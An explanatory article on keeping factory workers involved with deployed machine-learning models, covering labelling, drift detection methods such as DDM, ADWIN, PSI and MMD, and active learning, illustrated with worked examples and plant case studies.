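# Keeping people involved with industrial machine-learning models after deployment

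## Deployed factory models and the people who work with them

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples, not from a programmer. Manufacturers train such models on records of past production. A *deployed model* is one whose outputs a plant uses in live production. Roper Corp., a GE Appliances plant in LaFayette, Georgia, has trained cameras and sensors throughout the building, according to Michigan Public's *'It can outthink me'* (2026). If a camera spots the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to signal workers to come running. A stopped line can cost the company $300 to $500 a minute, so a ten-minute stop over a gasket that was actually correct could cost $3,000 to $5,000.

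The first person to check finds out whether the camera system was correct. That finding helps the production line immediately, but it helps the model only if someone records it and someone else later uses the record. Without such corrections, the model becomes steadily more outdated because suppliers, tools and products keep changing after the training data ends.

### Four uses, and what counts as a correct answer

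The recorded correct answer for one case is its *label*. Models learn from labels, and people need fresh ones to find out whether a deployed model is still right. What a label is, and how long a plant waits for it, depends a good deal on the use. (Plants differ, so the waiting times that follow are only illustrations.)

In visual inspection, a model sorts camera images of parts into good and defective. GM's own account, *How smarter AI tools help build better vehicles*, describes a system that checks every weld on every car body, where people used to check four parts a shift by hand. Workers confirm the results on a dashboard, which they also use when they inspect the vehicle in person. The label for an image comes from someone who has looked at the part. An inspector beside the line can provide it in seconds or minutes. If a weld fails in a customer's car, the label might arrive a year later,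 and by then nobody may connect it with the original image.

A *soft sensor* estimates a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure from quantities that instruments measure continuously. For example, the model in *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (2025) estimates the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank from 22 easily measured process variables. The labels for a soft sensor are laboratory values, which might take some hours to obtain. *A Text-Based Knowledge-Embedded Soft Sensing Modeling Approach for General Industrial Process Tasks* (2025) points out that some key variables are expensive to measure, so labels are also few. A soft sensor could easily give estimates every minute but get only three laboratory values a day to check them against.

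Predictive maintenance means forecasting a breakdown early enough to repair the machine first. At GE Appliances, the warning sign may be a motor that runs hot. The label records whether a fault occurred, and people have to agree that it did. In *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a case counts as positive if at least one confirmed fault falls within a set interval. The researchers confirmed a fault when two of three sources agreed (operator logs, fault codes from the machine's controller, and maintenance records), and experts reviewed the cases that this rule left unresolved. A plant must wait until the interval ends to assign a "no fault" label, which takes seven days for a seven-day forecast. "Fault" labels are scarce because machines seldom fail. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in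 Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) notes that one machine may have so few failures that training a separate model for it is often unrealistic, so engineers borrow data from other machines.

Control recommendations are the hardest case. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes three years of running a system that makes them in automotive manufacturing. The system uses a pair of models for each product on each line. A process model learns from past sensor data how the line responds to its settings. A control policy then learns, by trial and error on the process model, to recommend setpoints (target values for the machine settings) that keep quality within specification. Labelling data for the process model takes almost no extra work, because the next sensor readings show whether its forecast was right. The control policy has no label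 in the ordinary sense, because the plant's data only show what happened at the settings it used, not what would have happened at others.

### A project plan that ends at deployment

Most advice on running such projects derives from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Daimler-Benz conceived it in 1996 together with the computer company NCR and the software firm now known as SPSS, and *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) describes it in full. Its six phases are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

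A recent foundry project, *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026), illustrates these phases. For business understanding, the team identified the foundry's main quality problems, such as recurring casting defects, and what they cost. For data understanding, it collected records from the coremaking machines, maintenance logs and defect reports, and checked their quality. During data preparation, it combined them into one clean data set. In modelling, the team fitted algorithms that relate machine settings and maintenance to defects, and in evaluation it assessed whether the results were reliable enough to base decisions on. For deployment, the last phase, it outlined how the foundry could use the findings to warn operators about suspect cores before casting.

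The problem is in that last phase, deployment. Chapman and colleagues write that data mining does not end when a solution is deployed, and they make planning for monitoring and maintenance one of the four deployment tasks. They raise good questions about it: how will people monitor accuracy, when should they stop using the model, and what should happen then? But this task only produces a plan. The next two tasks are the final report and the project review, and then the project ends. The continuation they describe is a new project with new business questions. They also repeat a common estimate that deployment takes 5 to 10 percent of a project's effort, compared with 50 to 70 percent for data preparation.

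A maintenance plan may exist only on paper just as the team that wrote it hands in its report and moves on to other work. CRISP-DM allows a team to name an owner for the plan, and a careful team would, but it has no later phase to account for the owner's hours and budget.

Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020) objected that CRISP-DM does not cover models that make real-time decisions over a long period. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, their proposal from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, adds a phase called monitoring and maintenance. Its tasks are to check whether the model has gone stale and, if it has, to collect new data, pay for labels (which Studer and colleagues warn can be very expensive), update the model and evaluate it again before it goes live. The paper does not assign these tasks to anyone in particular.

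### Operators, data experts and business experts

In *Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models*, Tripathi, Muhr and colleagues (2020) name three groups of people who continue to work with a model after it is deployed.

*Data experts* are the data scientists and engineers who build, monitor and update the model. After launch they improve its accuracy, add missing context to its results, train it further, and look for other places in the company that could reuse it. *Business experts* are responsible for the production goal the model serves, such as cost, quality or throughput. They test the model's results against that goal and explain what they mean for the business. A model can get more accurate and still fail this test, for instance if it catches more scratches on a surface that no customer sees.

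*Operators* run a machine, process or inspection station and use the model's outputs. Tripathi and colleagues want the model to be transparent enough for operators to judge its predictions, and they want people to override the machine in exceptional cases. They also note that operators or technical experts usually do the labelling in a factory, sometimes by intuition and without a strict protocol. The operator's part is otherwise the least developed of the three, even though operators are the people most likely to see a wrong output next to the actual part. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), a study of user feedback in general, mentions that involving end users can help because they may notice when a deployed system begins to falter.

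Tripathi and colleagues' central warning is that the interaction between people and model "must not fizzle out after the deployment of the model". They reason that the factory changes, and a model can keep up with those changes only if people keep feeding it new cases. The argument is sensible, but the paper is a review, and they did not test the claim or compare plants that kept operators involved with plants that did not. Whether involvement fades after deployment is a separate question that also needs field evidence.

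Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021) come somewhat closer to a test in *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*. They trained an image classifier on 400 pictures of Philips products, half of them good and half bad. They compared ordinary training with two variations that imitate human help, one with additional labelled images and one with extra weight on the cases the classifier found hard. They report notable gains. However, no inspector took part; the labels already existed, and the experimenters emulated the human. The result supports the unsurprising view that more labels and better-chosen examples help a small classifier. It is still unknown whether busy inspectors would supply those labels shift after shift.

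Tripathi and colleagues cite one work for the "fizzle out" sentence, an article on interactive machine learning called *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014). *Power to the People* opens with a criticism of the usual way of working, using the example of machine-learning specialists who were grouping proteins for a team of biochemists. The specialists would produce a grouping, hear at a meeting that two particular proteins did not belong together, adjust the parameters and hold another meeting. They got so tired of this that they wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

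Amershi and colleagues define interactive machine learning as machine learning whose updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (the change is small). In Crayons, one of their examples, a user paints a few strokes on an image to mark foreground and background, sees how the program divides the image, and paints more strokes wherever the division is wrong.

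Some of this does not carry over to a factory. The Crayons user builds and uses the model in the same sitting, so there is no launch after which involvement could lapse, and the user can fix a bad update with one more brushstroke. A factory model does have a launch date, and a bad update to it can stop a production line. Manufacturers have good reason to want operators' corrections to reach the model, but much less reason to want each correction to change the live model immediately.

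### Approving an output and teaching a model

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for two different jobs. One is approving or rejecting each output before the plant acts on it, which leaves the model unchanged. The other is teaching the model through corrections, which go into a data set and change how it behaves later. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, advise anybody who meets the phrase to ask whether the person is involved in training or in decisions, and they stress that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. Approval also has a problem, since in a survey they cite of more than a hundred studies, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks.

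When a worker confirms a weld on GM's dashboard, the click is an approval. It also helps teach the model only if the system stores it with the weld's data and a data expert later trains the model on it. One operator can do both jobs. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory workers and AI, describes operators who keep the final say over a recommendation while their feedback refines the model, but it concludes that theory about such arrangements is well ahead of field-validated use.

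Gu and colleagues run a system that scans each plant's models every week, retrains those that need it and usually promotes the new versions without human intervention. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) reports that operators reject 23% of the control policies that pass the accuracy tests, unless the release process also scores policies for operator trust. This figure alone doesn't show whether the tests miss something that operators know or operators distrust some policies that would have worked.

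Where people's feedback does reach the model, the work goes round like this:

1. The model gives an output, and an operator acts on it.
2. Somebody records the correct answer for at least some of the cases.
3. A data expert compares outputs with labels and looks for signs that production has changed.
4. The data expert and the business expert decide whether an update is worth its cost.
5. The data expert corrects the model or retrains it. *Retraining* means fitting the model again on a data set that includes newer production data.
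6. The team tests the updated model, then releases it or keeps the old one, and the loop begins again.

### A worked example: 10,000 parts a day

Suppose a line makes 10,000 parts a day and 100 of them are defective. A camera model flags 150 parts. Of these, 80 are defective and 70 are fine, so the model misses 20 defective parts.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
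| Not flagged | 20 | 9,830 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model's *precision*, the share of flagged parts that are defective, is 80 / 150, or 53%. Its *recall*, the share of defective parts that it flags, is 80 / 100, or 80%. The business expert has to decide which matters more by weighing 70 needless inspections against 20 bad parts that leave the plant.

Plain accuracy, the share of all parts that the model gets right, is close to useless here. The model is right about 9,910 of 10,000 parts, or 99.1%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99.0%. That model would also meet the "accuracy greater than 97%" that Studer and colleagues use as their example of a minimum target for a quality check. They add that data experts might go on to optimise the true-positive rate, which is another name for recall. Tripathi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in engine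 testing, where faulty engines are so few that a model's predictions lean towards "good".

The plant can also measure precision more easily than recall. Inspectors who check the 150 flagged parts can calculate precision by the end of the day, but they cannot calculate recall because the 20 missed parts are among the 9,850 that nobody checked, roughly one in every 490.

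## How production conditions change and how the change is detected

The counts in that table hold for one day. A month later, the same camera model, unaltered, might miss 40 defective parts instead of 20 because the parts, the lighting or the customer's standard has changed.

*Operating visual machine learning systems in a manufacturing environment* (Mascha, 2026) describes a neural network that inspects a laser weld inside a headlight lamp at Osram's plant in Herbrechtingen, Germany. A process engineer labelled 5,000 pictures from three days of production. The network got close to 100 percent of the validation pictures right, which are pictures kept out of training to test the model. When the network then ran on the live line in parallel with the older inspection system, its performance fell quickly and it overlooked critical defects.

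### Input drift and concept drift

A model receives an input x, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, for which the correct answer is y. *Input drift* is a change in P(x), how often each kind of input occurs. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x), how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input.

*Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024), a dissertation from Darmstadt, gives a simple example of input drift, in which temperature sensors read slightly higher in summer than in winter but the product comes out the same. Concept drift occurred during Osram's weld inspection project, when people changed their view of what counts as a good weld and the team had to relabel some existing "defect" pictures as "OK" and some "OK" pictures as "defect".

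Much of the literature, including Jourdan's dissertation, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(x, y), the product of P(y|x) and P(x). This is understandable, because the two often change together. Suppose a mark appears on half of all defective parts and on 1% of good ones. If 1% of parts are defective, a marked part has about a one-in-three chance of being defective. If the defect rate rises to 5%, marks become more common (input drift), and the chance that a marked part is defective rises to nearly three in four (concept drift), even though defects look the same as before.

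### What changes in a factory, and how fast

Jourdan reports interviews with 15 machine-learning practitioners, 13 of whom knew the problem from their own work. The causes they mentioned repeatedly were sensor trouble, seasons, changes to the machine or product, network and hardware failures, and changes in material. These causes follow quite different patterns over time, which affects how easy they are to detect.

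A new lot of material changes production conditions suddenly. When a line starts using steel from a second supplier, the next part can behave differently, and the old conditions may return with the next delivery.

Vibration rises gradually as a cutting tool dulls and drops back when maintenance staff fit a new one, so a plot of a month's vibration has a sawtooth shape. If the training data cover several complete tool lives, they already include this pattern, and there is little reason to call it drift. But a model trained only on data from fresh tools will receive inputs unlike its training data towards the end of every tool's life.

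Seasonal changes recur, but a model trained on a few weeks of data has had no examples from the other seasons. Even where seasons have no effect, a few days of data can be too little. Osram's first pictures did not show how much its unstable light source varied over longer periods, so people had to label more pictures taken over several weeks.

Sensor readings can change suddenly or gradually. A broken cable alters a reading at once, while an ageing thermometer's reading might drift by a degree over a year. Recalibrating the thermometer then corrects the reading in minutes, which suddenly changes the model's inputs. This can do real damage if someone has meanwhile retrained the model on the false readings. A data expert who finds drift in the data should therefore check the sensor before changing the model. Three of the practitioners had traced model problems to faulty equipment or network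 problems.

New product variants arrive suddenly on the day of the changeover and recur whenever the plant makes them again. New kinds of defect appear unpredictably. For example, Osram's early pictures included lamps with one stray bead of weld metal, but after a month of operation, lamps with two beads appeared and the network misclassified them.

### Detection with labels

If labels keep coming in, the most direct method is to track the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it leaves its expected range. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues introduced in 2004, does this as follows:

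1. After each labelled case, calculate p, the share of cases so far that the model got wrong, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases.
2. Remember the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s climbs to p_min + 2 × s_min, issue a warning and start saving the new cases.
4. If it climbs to p_min + 3 × s_min, declare drift. The cases saved since the warning are available for training a new model, and the count starts again.

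Suppose a model has made 20 errors in 400 labelled cases. Its error rate p is then 5%, with a standard deviation s of about 1.1 percentage points, so the warning level is 7.2% and the drift level is 8.3%. If the true error rate doubles to 10%, and errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 120 more labels and the alarm after about 350. The delay is long because p is an average over the whole history, including the 400 cases from before the change. Gradual drift is even harder for DDM to detect.

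ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, tries to fix this by forgetting. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Each time a result arrives, the algorithm tries different ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part and compares the two error rates. If they differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and reports a change. Otherwise the window grows. In the basic version the threshold is

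√( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ is the tolerance for false alarms that the user chooses. The threshold shrinks as evidence accumulates. With δ at 0.05 and 400 older cases at 5% error, ADWIN needs about 110 newer cases to confirm a jump to 30%. DDM would need fewer than 40, but it comes without ADWIN's mathematical limit on false alarms.

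Both methods need labels. For the soft sensor, an estimate would count as wrong if it missed the laboratory value by more than some tolerance. At three laboratory values a day, collecting 350 would take almost four months. Jourdan leaves error tracking out of the proposed methods for this reason, arguing that continuous access to true labels would typically make the model unnecessary.

People can estimate a model's error rate without labelling every case by checking an *audit sample*, meaning cases picked at random regardless of the model's output. This is slow when errors are rare. On a line with 10,000 parts and 20 missed defects a day, inspectors who audit 50 parts a day would find a missed defect about once every ten days.

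### Detection without labels

The alternative is to compare recent inputs with the training inputs, which takes no inspection time. The *population stability index* (PSI) divides a measurement's range into bins and compares each bin's share of the training inputs, p, with its share of the recent inputs, q. Each bin contributes (q − p) × ln(q/p), and the PSI is the sum.

Say a model sorts scratched parts by the length of the scratch, and the bins each held a quarter of the training data:

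| Scratch length | Training | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 mm | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| 1–2 mm | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| 2–3 mm | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| 3–4 mm | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.228 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a major one. Some people put the upper limit at 0.2, which would make the 0.23 in this example a major change. These limits are rules of thumb from credit scoring, where lenders use the PSI to check whether this year's applicants resemble last year's. No one derived them from changes in model accuracy, in factories or elsewhere.

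The customary thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) also ignore sample size. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages roughly the number of bins minus one, multiplied by (1/N + 1/M), where N and M are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bins, 40 recent parts and a very large training set, that is about 0.22, which a plant would read as a moderate change even though it is due to chance alone. With 10,000 recent parts, the chance level is about 0.001, so a PSI of 0.05 would be a real change, but people following the customary thresholds would ignore it.

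The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* takes sample size into account. It compares the share of training data and the share of current data at or below each value, and finds the largest gap between them. In training, 50% of scratches were under 2 mm, and now 30% are, so the gap (measured at the bin edges) is 20 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/N + 1/M), where N and M are the sample sizes. For two samples of 100, the threshold is 19 points, so the 20-point gap is just large enough. For two samples of 10,000, it is about 2 points, so the test will also detect real differences that are too small to matter on the line.

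Testing each of a machine's many sensors separately makes a false alarm more likely. With 48 independent measurements tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 91%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares training cases with recent ones across all measurements at once. It needs a similarity score for any two cases, close to 1 if their readings nearly agree and close to 0 if they are far apart. The software adds the average similarity between two training cases to the average similarity between two recent cases, then subtracts twice the average similarity between a training case and a recent one. If both groups come from the same conditions, the result is about zero. To judge how large a value chance could produce, the software repeatedly shuffles all the cases into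 two random groups and recalculates. MMD can detect unusual combinations of readings, such as high spindle current with low vibration, which may each be common but never have occurred together.

### False alarms and silent failures

None of these tests involves the correct answer, so they can mislead in both directions. Take the scratch model again and suppose it rejects parts with scratches over 2 mm, which is exactly what the customer wants. When scratches get longer, the PSI rises to 0.23. The model still sorts every part correctly. (The plant does have a problem, with 70% of scratched parts now over the limit and not 50%, but the model isn't the cause and retraining would not help.)

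Now suppose the scratches go back to 25% in each bin, and the customer lowers the limit to 1 mm. The model still accepts parts with scratches between 1 and 2 mm, so it gets a quarter of all scratched parts wrong. The inputs match the training data exactly, so PSI is zero and the other two tests detect no change.

Jourdan acknowledges the second weakness but calls drift of this kind "rather exotic in real-world applications", having found it in neither the case studies nor the relevant literature. The relabelled welds at Osram are a fairly ordinary counterexample. Customers and quality departments revise their standards, and researchers who work with a fixed data set and fixed labels would probably rarely see the resulting drift.

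### Experiments on manufacturing data

Jourdan tested the label-free methods on a small milling machine in Darmstadt. Seven models learned to tell sharp cutters from worn ones by their vibration. Jourdan then changed one condition at a time, after noting how much effect to expect:

| Change | Expected effect | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.5% |
| Workpiece mounted 0.2 mm crooked | Low | 95.8% |
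| More powerful spindle motor | Low | 83.4% |
| Cutter with three cutting edges instead of two | High | 55.1% |
| Feed rate 10% faster | High | 53.7% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a 10% faster feed made the models nearly worthless.

Standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD tests on 48 vibration features raised an alarm almost every time, even when nothing had changed. This happened because both tests assume independent cases, and a machine's recent readings are not independent. Fifty consecutive ten-second readings come from one tool in one state of wear, so they never resemble a training set that mixes sharp and worn tools.

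Jourdan's solution, localized reference drift detection, compares each batch of recent readings only with its nearest neighbours in the reference data. The tests that raised an alarm every time had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.67. At its strictest setting, the new method scored about 0.92 on the three harmful changes. It hardly ever raised an alarm for the crooked workpiece, correctly, since accuracy had barely dropped.

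Another approach is to monitor the model's confidence. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the confidence of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) scored 0.92 or better on the same three changes. The test scored zero on the confidence of a single decision tree and did poorly on that of the neural networks. The neural network results fit Mascha's warning that these models often have high confidence on inputs unlike any they were trained on. Confidence is a usable signal for some models, so a plant would have to test its own.

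A second experiment is closer to ordinary ageing. Researchers in Darmstadt milled 392 pockets into steel plates in summer 2020 and another 196 about a year and a half later, on the same machine and to the same design. Jourdan trained eight models on the first series to predict whether one feature of each pocket was within tolerance. Their average accuracy fell from 94% on the first series to 52% on the second. Since 79% of the pockets in the second series were good, a model that always predicted "good" would have been more accurate than all eight. Nobody could name a single cause. MMD detected the change reliably, with F1 scores of at least 0.97. However, Jourdan had shuffled the data, which removes the dependence between neighbouring readings that spoiled the milling test.

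These experiments date from before 2024 and compare one set of conditions with another. Jourdan notes that slow drift remained untested. In *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025) report a more recent comparison that follows a process over time. They worked with the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm on a model for vacuum pumps. The model uses the first two minutes of a pumping cycle to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach by the end, so that staff can stop a bad cycle early. A cycle lasts up to 20 minutes, and the lowest pressure actually reached, which serves as the label, is known when it ends.

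They compared updates on a fixed schedule with updates triggered by a drift detector. The detector learns how much a stretch of data from that plant normally differs from the reference, and triggers an update when a new stretch differs unusually. It uses this plant-specific standard instead of a customary cut-off like those for the PSI.

| Updating method | Number of updates | Mean absolute error |
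|---|---|---|
| Drift-triggered, most sensitive setting | 20 | Below 0.51 |
| Fixed schedule, shortest interval | 30 | Below 0.58 |

So the detector achieved a lower error with a third fewer updates, presumably because the updates came when they were needed. Within each method, more updates also meant better predictions. It is one process in one plant, and one where labels arrive quickly and for free, which makes frequent updating unusually easy. (Detection can also trigger a smaller update, as in work on sintering that pairs it with fine-tuning.)

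### What people know before the data show it

Every detection method described so far needs data from after the change. A buyer who has signed with a new steel supplier knows about the change weeks before the first part is made from the new steel, and a fitter who replaces a spindle motor knows the same day. If they tell the data expert, the expert doesn't have to wait for 350 labels to detect the change.

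Jourdan's third case study relies on knowledge of this kind. A chemical company sieves pigment through a fine mesh that sometimes tears. Workers check the mesh through a window every two hours, but dust often hides the damage. A model can recognise a tear from the vibration. However, a new mesh or pigment also changes the vibration permanently, as a tear does, so a drift detector can't tell a tear from a harmless change. Jourdan therefore used the changeover between production runs as the trigger for retraining. When a run starts, the software records two hours of vibration and trains a new model on it.

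This works only if the mesh is intact for those two hours, which the plant's experts said it would be. A tear during that time would go undetected. After the system went live on two machines in late 2023, two tears occurred, and a later check confirmed that the model had detected both. That is encouraging, but two tears are too few to estimate a detection rate. Known events also matter in the automotive system that Gu and colleagues run, where equipment or process changes that people already knew about triggered most of the retraining.

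People can know that something has changed and still misjudge how much it will affect a model. Jourdan expected the new spindle motor to have little effect, but it lowered the models' performance by 15 percentage points. People are also poor at noticing changes that nobody decided on. At Osram, the position of the weld in the picture shifted slightly at some point. The network's scores changed, and operators could not see why pictures that looked alike to them got different results. The developer was able to fix the fault, but it did lasting damage to the operators' confidence in the system. Statistical methods are better suited to detecting this sort of slow or invisible change.

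The knowledge needed to interpret a drift alarm also has to reach the person who receives it. That person must work out whether a supplier, a season or a sensor caused the drift, often for a model that another team built. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) quotes a machine-learning engineer complaining of "alert fatigue and the domain expertise necessary to know when to take action". The paper gives the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An advertising campaign that brings in younger customers does not harm the model, but a competitor's campaign that lures young customers away makes its predictions wrong. Both appear as input drift, and a monitoring system cannot tell them apart without labels.

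One proposal is to have experts describe in advance each event that might harm the model. For each event, an expert records what happens, how likely it is, how the inputs would shift, what to do about it and how sure they are. A process engineer might write that the second supplier's steel raises average spindle current by 8%, give or take 2. When an input test raises an alarm, the software calculates a Bayes factor for each scenario, which is the ratio of how well the scenario explains the recent data to how well the original training conditions do. The engineer on duty sees the factor for each scenario, or the system carries out the planned response automatically if the top-ranked scenario's factor is high enough.

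Leest and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated scenarios, with a Bayes factor of 5 as the threshold. The method identified scenarios most accurately when the experts' estimates were close to the truth and the experts were sure of them. A poor estimate could still lead to the right scenario if the expert had said they were unsure. Leest and colleagues still had to carry out workshops, surveys and interviews to find out whether real experts can supply such numbers and whether engineers would find the result useful.

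The method also starts only after an input test raises an alarm, so a change like Osram's new standard for a good weld would never trigger it. When a standard changes, the person who changed it has to tell the person who looks after the model.

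## Asking operators for judgments and checking how reliable they are

A new standard also makes some of the old labels wrong, so people have to supply new ones. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, inspectors can look at only a fraction of them, so someone has to choose which parts they inspect.

### Which parts are worth a review

A review pays off if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. For a part with defect probability p, that means

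p × cost of a miss > cost of a review

If a review costs 2 euros of an inspector's time and a defective part that reaches the customer costs 200 euros, a part is worth reviewing when its probability of being defective is above 2 / 200, or 1%. A part that is 98% likely to be good is therefore still worth checking.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 parts were defective, so the average part is exactly at break-even. Reviewing everything would cost 20,000 euros a day, and reviewing nothing would cost the same in missed defects. With the camera model, the 150 reviews cost 300 euros and the 20 missed defects cost 4,000, for a total of 4,300. The unflagged parts have an average defect probability of 0.2%, but some are probably above 1%, and the plant would save money by reviewing those as well.

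Parts that are very likely to be defective are not worth reviewing either. If a good part is worth 20 euros, scrapping a suspect part without review is cheaper than reviewing it once its chance of being defective exceeds 90%. Inspectors would then see only parts with a 1% to 90% chance of being defective, but the plant would never learn whether the unreviewed parts were good.

All this requires probabilities, but many models only produce a score that ranks parts from less to more suspicious. A model is *calibrated* if about 1% of the parts it scores at 1% are defective, and likewise for every other score. Suppose 1,000 parts a day get a score of 0.5%, but 3% of them are defective. The plant would release them all without review, saving 2,000 euros but losing 6,000 on the 30 missed defects.

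The usual fix is to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. One common curve, Platt scaling, is P = 1 / (1 + e^(Af + B)), where f is the score and A and B are numbers fitted to the labels. Checking probabilities near 1% takes a lot of labels. Out of 500 parts with a true defect probability of 1%, five would be defective on average, but a sample could easily contain two or eight. Calibration also goes out of date when the defect rate changes.

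Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection in Manufacturing*, proposed ways to measure calibration without labels by treating the model's predictions as correct. Their measures correlated only moderately (0.50 to 0.61) with the standard label-based measure, so a plant could use them as a rough warning but would still need labels to set a 1% threshold.

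### Choosing cases that teach the model

The cost rule picks parts whose review protects the customer, but a data expert who wants to improve the model might prefer different ones. In *active learning*, an algorithm chooses which cases people label. Its best-known form is *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the cases with the least certain predictions. A part scored at 2% is worth reviewing under the cost rule, but its label will nearly always confirm the prediction, so it is less likely to improve the model than a label for a part scored at 50%.

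With more than two possible answers, there are several ways to define "least sure". For example, a model that sorts printed logos into good, double-printed and interrupted might give one image probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and another 40%, 30% and 30%. Least-confidence sampling picks the second image, because its top probability is lower. Margin sampling picks the first, because its top two probabilities are closer together. Entropy sampling picks the second, because its probability is spread more evenly over all the answers. Tabernik and Skočaj (2024), in *Active learning with mixed supervision for surface defect detection*, tried all three for choosing the images in which people should outline surface defects precisely by hand. Another approach, query by committee, trains several models and sends people the cases on which the models disagree most.

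A simpler rule for when to ask people may be enough in a factory. *A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts in quality monitoring applications* (Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Fraunhofer, the German applied-research organisation, for plants whose products and defects change often. The system asks for human feedback only when the model's prediction is at risk of being wrong, then uses the answers to adapt the model. In tests on two applications, asking whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold gave a good trade-off between manual effort and accuracy. However, the system would not ask about mistakes the model made confidently, for instance on a new kind of defect.

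The experiment by Rožanec and colleagues gives some idea of how much labelling active learning can save. They used 3,518 images of logos on Philips shavers, trained five kinds of model on half of them, and treated another three tenths as an unlabelled pool. They then added images from the pool, with their labels, to the training data, either in random order or with the most uncertain image first. The table gives the average AUC of the five models, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks an image of a given class above an image from another class (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect).

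| Order of labelling | During the first quarter of the labels | During the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| Most uncertain first | 0.859 | 0.869 |

Both orders eventually use up the whole pool, so the first column is the fairer comparison. Uncertainty sampling did nearly as well during its first quarter of labels as random sampling did during its last. That saves real labeling work, but the performance gain is small, since even the full pool added only about 0.02 to the AUC. Trajkova, Rožanec and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement between the first and last quarters with any of their strategies in an earlier experiment on the same images with a pool of about 350 (*Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products*, 2021).

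Rožanec and colleagues also let the model label images itself when its confidence was at least 95%. People then had 3 to 4% fewer images to label, and about 97% of the machine's labels were correct. Raising the threshold to 99% saved no labelling. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation Using GAN For Improved Automated Visual Inspection* (2022), which uses the same number of Philips images, labelling them all takes close to eight hours, or about eight seconds an image. At that speed, having roughly 100 fewer images to label saves about a quarter of an hour.

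### What to ask

The form of the question determines how much a data expert can learn from the answer. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes an inspection tool that outlines suspected defects on an image. The inspector accepts, rejects or adjusts each outline, and separately confirms the verdict on the whole image. This separation is useful because a model can reject a defective part for the wrong reason, for instance by outlining a reflection next to a real scratch, and a single "correct" button would hide that mistake.

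Adjusting an outline can also be much faster than drawing one. *Model-Assisted Labeling via Explainability for Visual Inspection of Civil Infrastructures* (2022) gives one example, in which refining a proposed outline of spalling (flaking concrete) took 31 seconds and drawing it from scratch took 180 seconds. However, an inspector who starts from the model's outline may be slower to notice damage outside it.

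It is better to ask operators about advice on machine settings after the fault is resolved, because they then know what worked. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool at the plastics manufacturer REHAU that leads operators through known faults to common solutions. After the fix, the tool asks whether the suggestion was helpful and correct, and a good report moves that suggestion up the list for the next operator.

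An operator who accepts or rejects a recommendation before acting on it can only give an opinion. A rejection without a reason is especially hard to use, because it might mean that the advice was wrong, that a pump was due for repair, or that the operator had no time. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma et al., 2023) reports on the EXPLAIN project, in which process experts can also comment on the model's reasons, for example when one sensor has an implausibly large influence on a prediction. Faubel and colleagues note that people bypass deployed models whose accuracy or explanations disappoint them, and the data expert then gets no feedback.

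### How often inspectors are wrong

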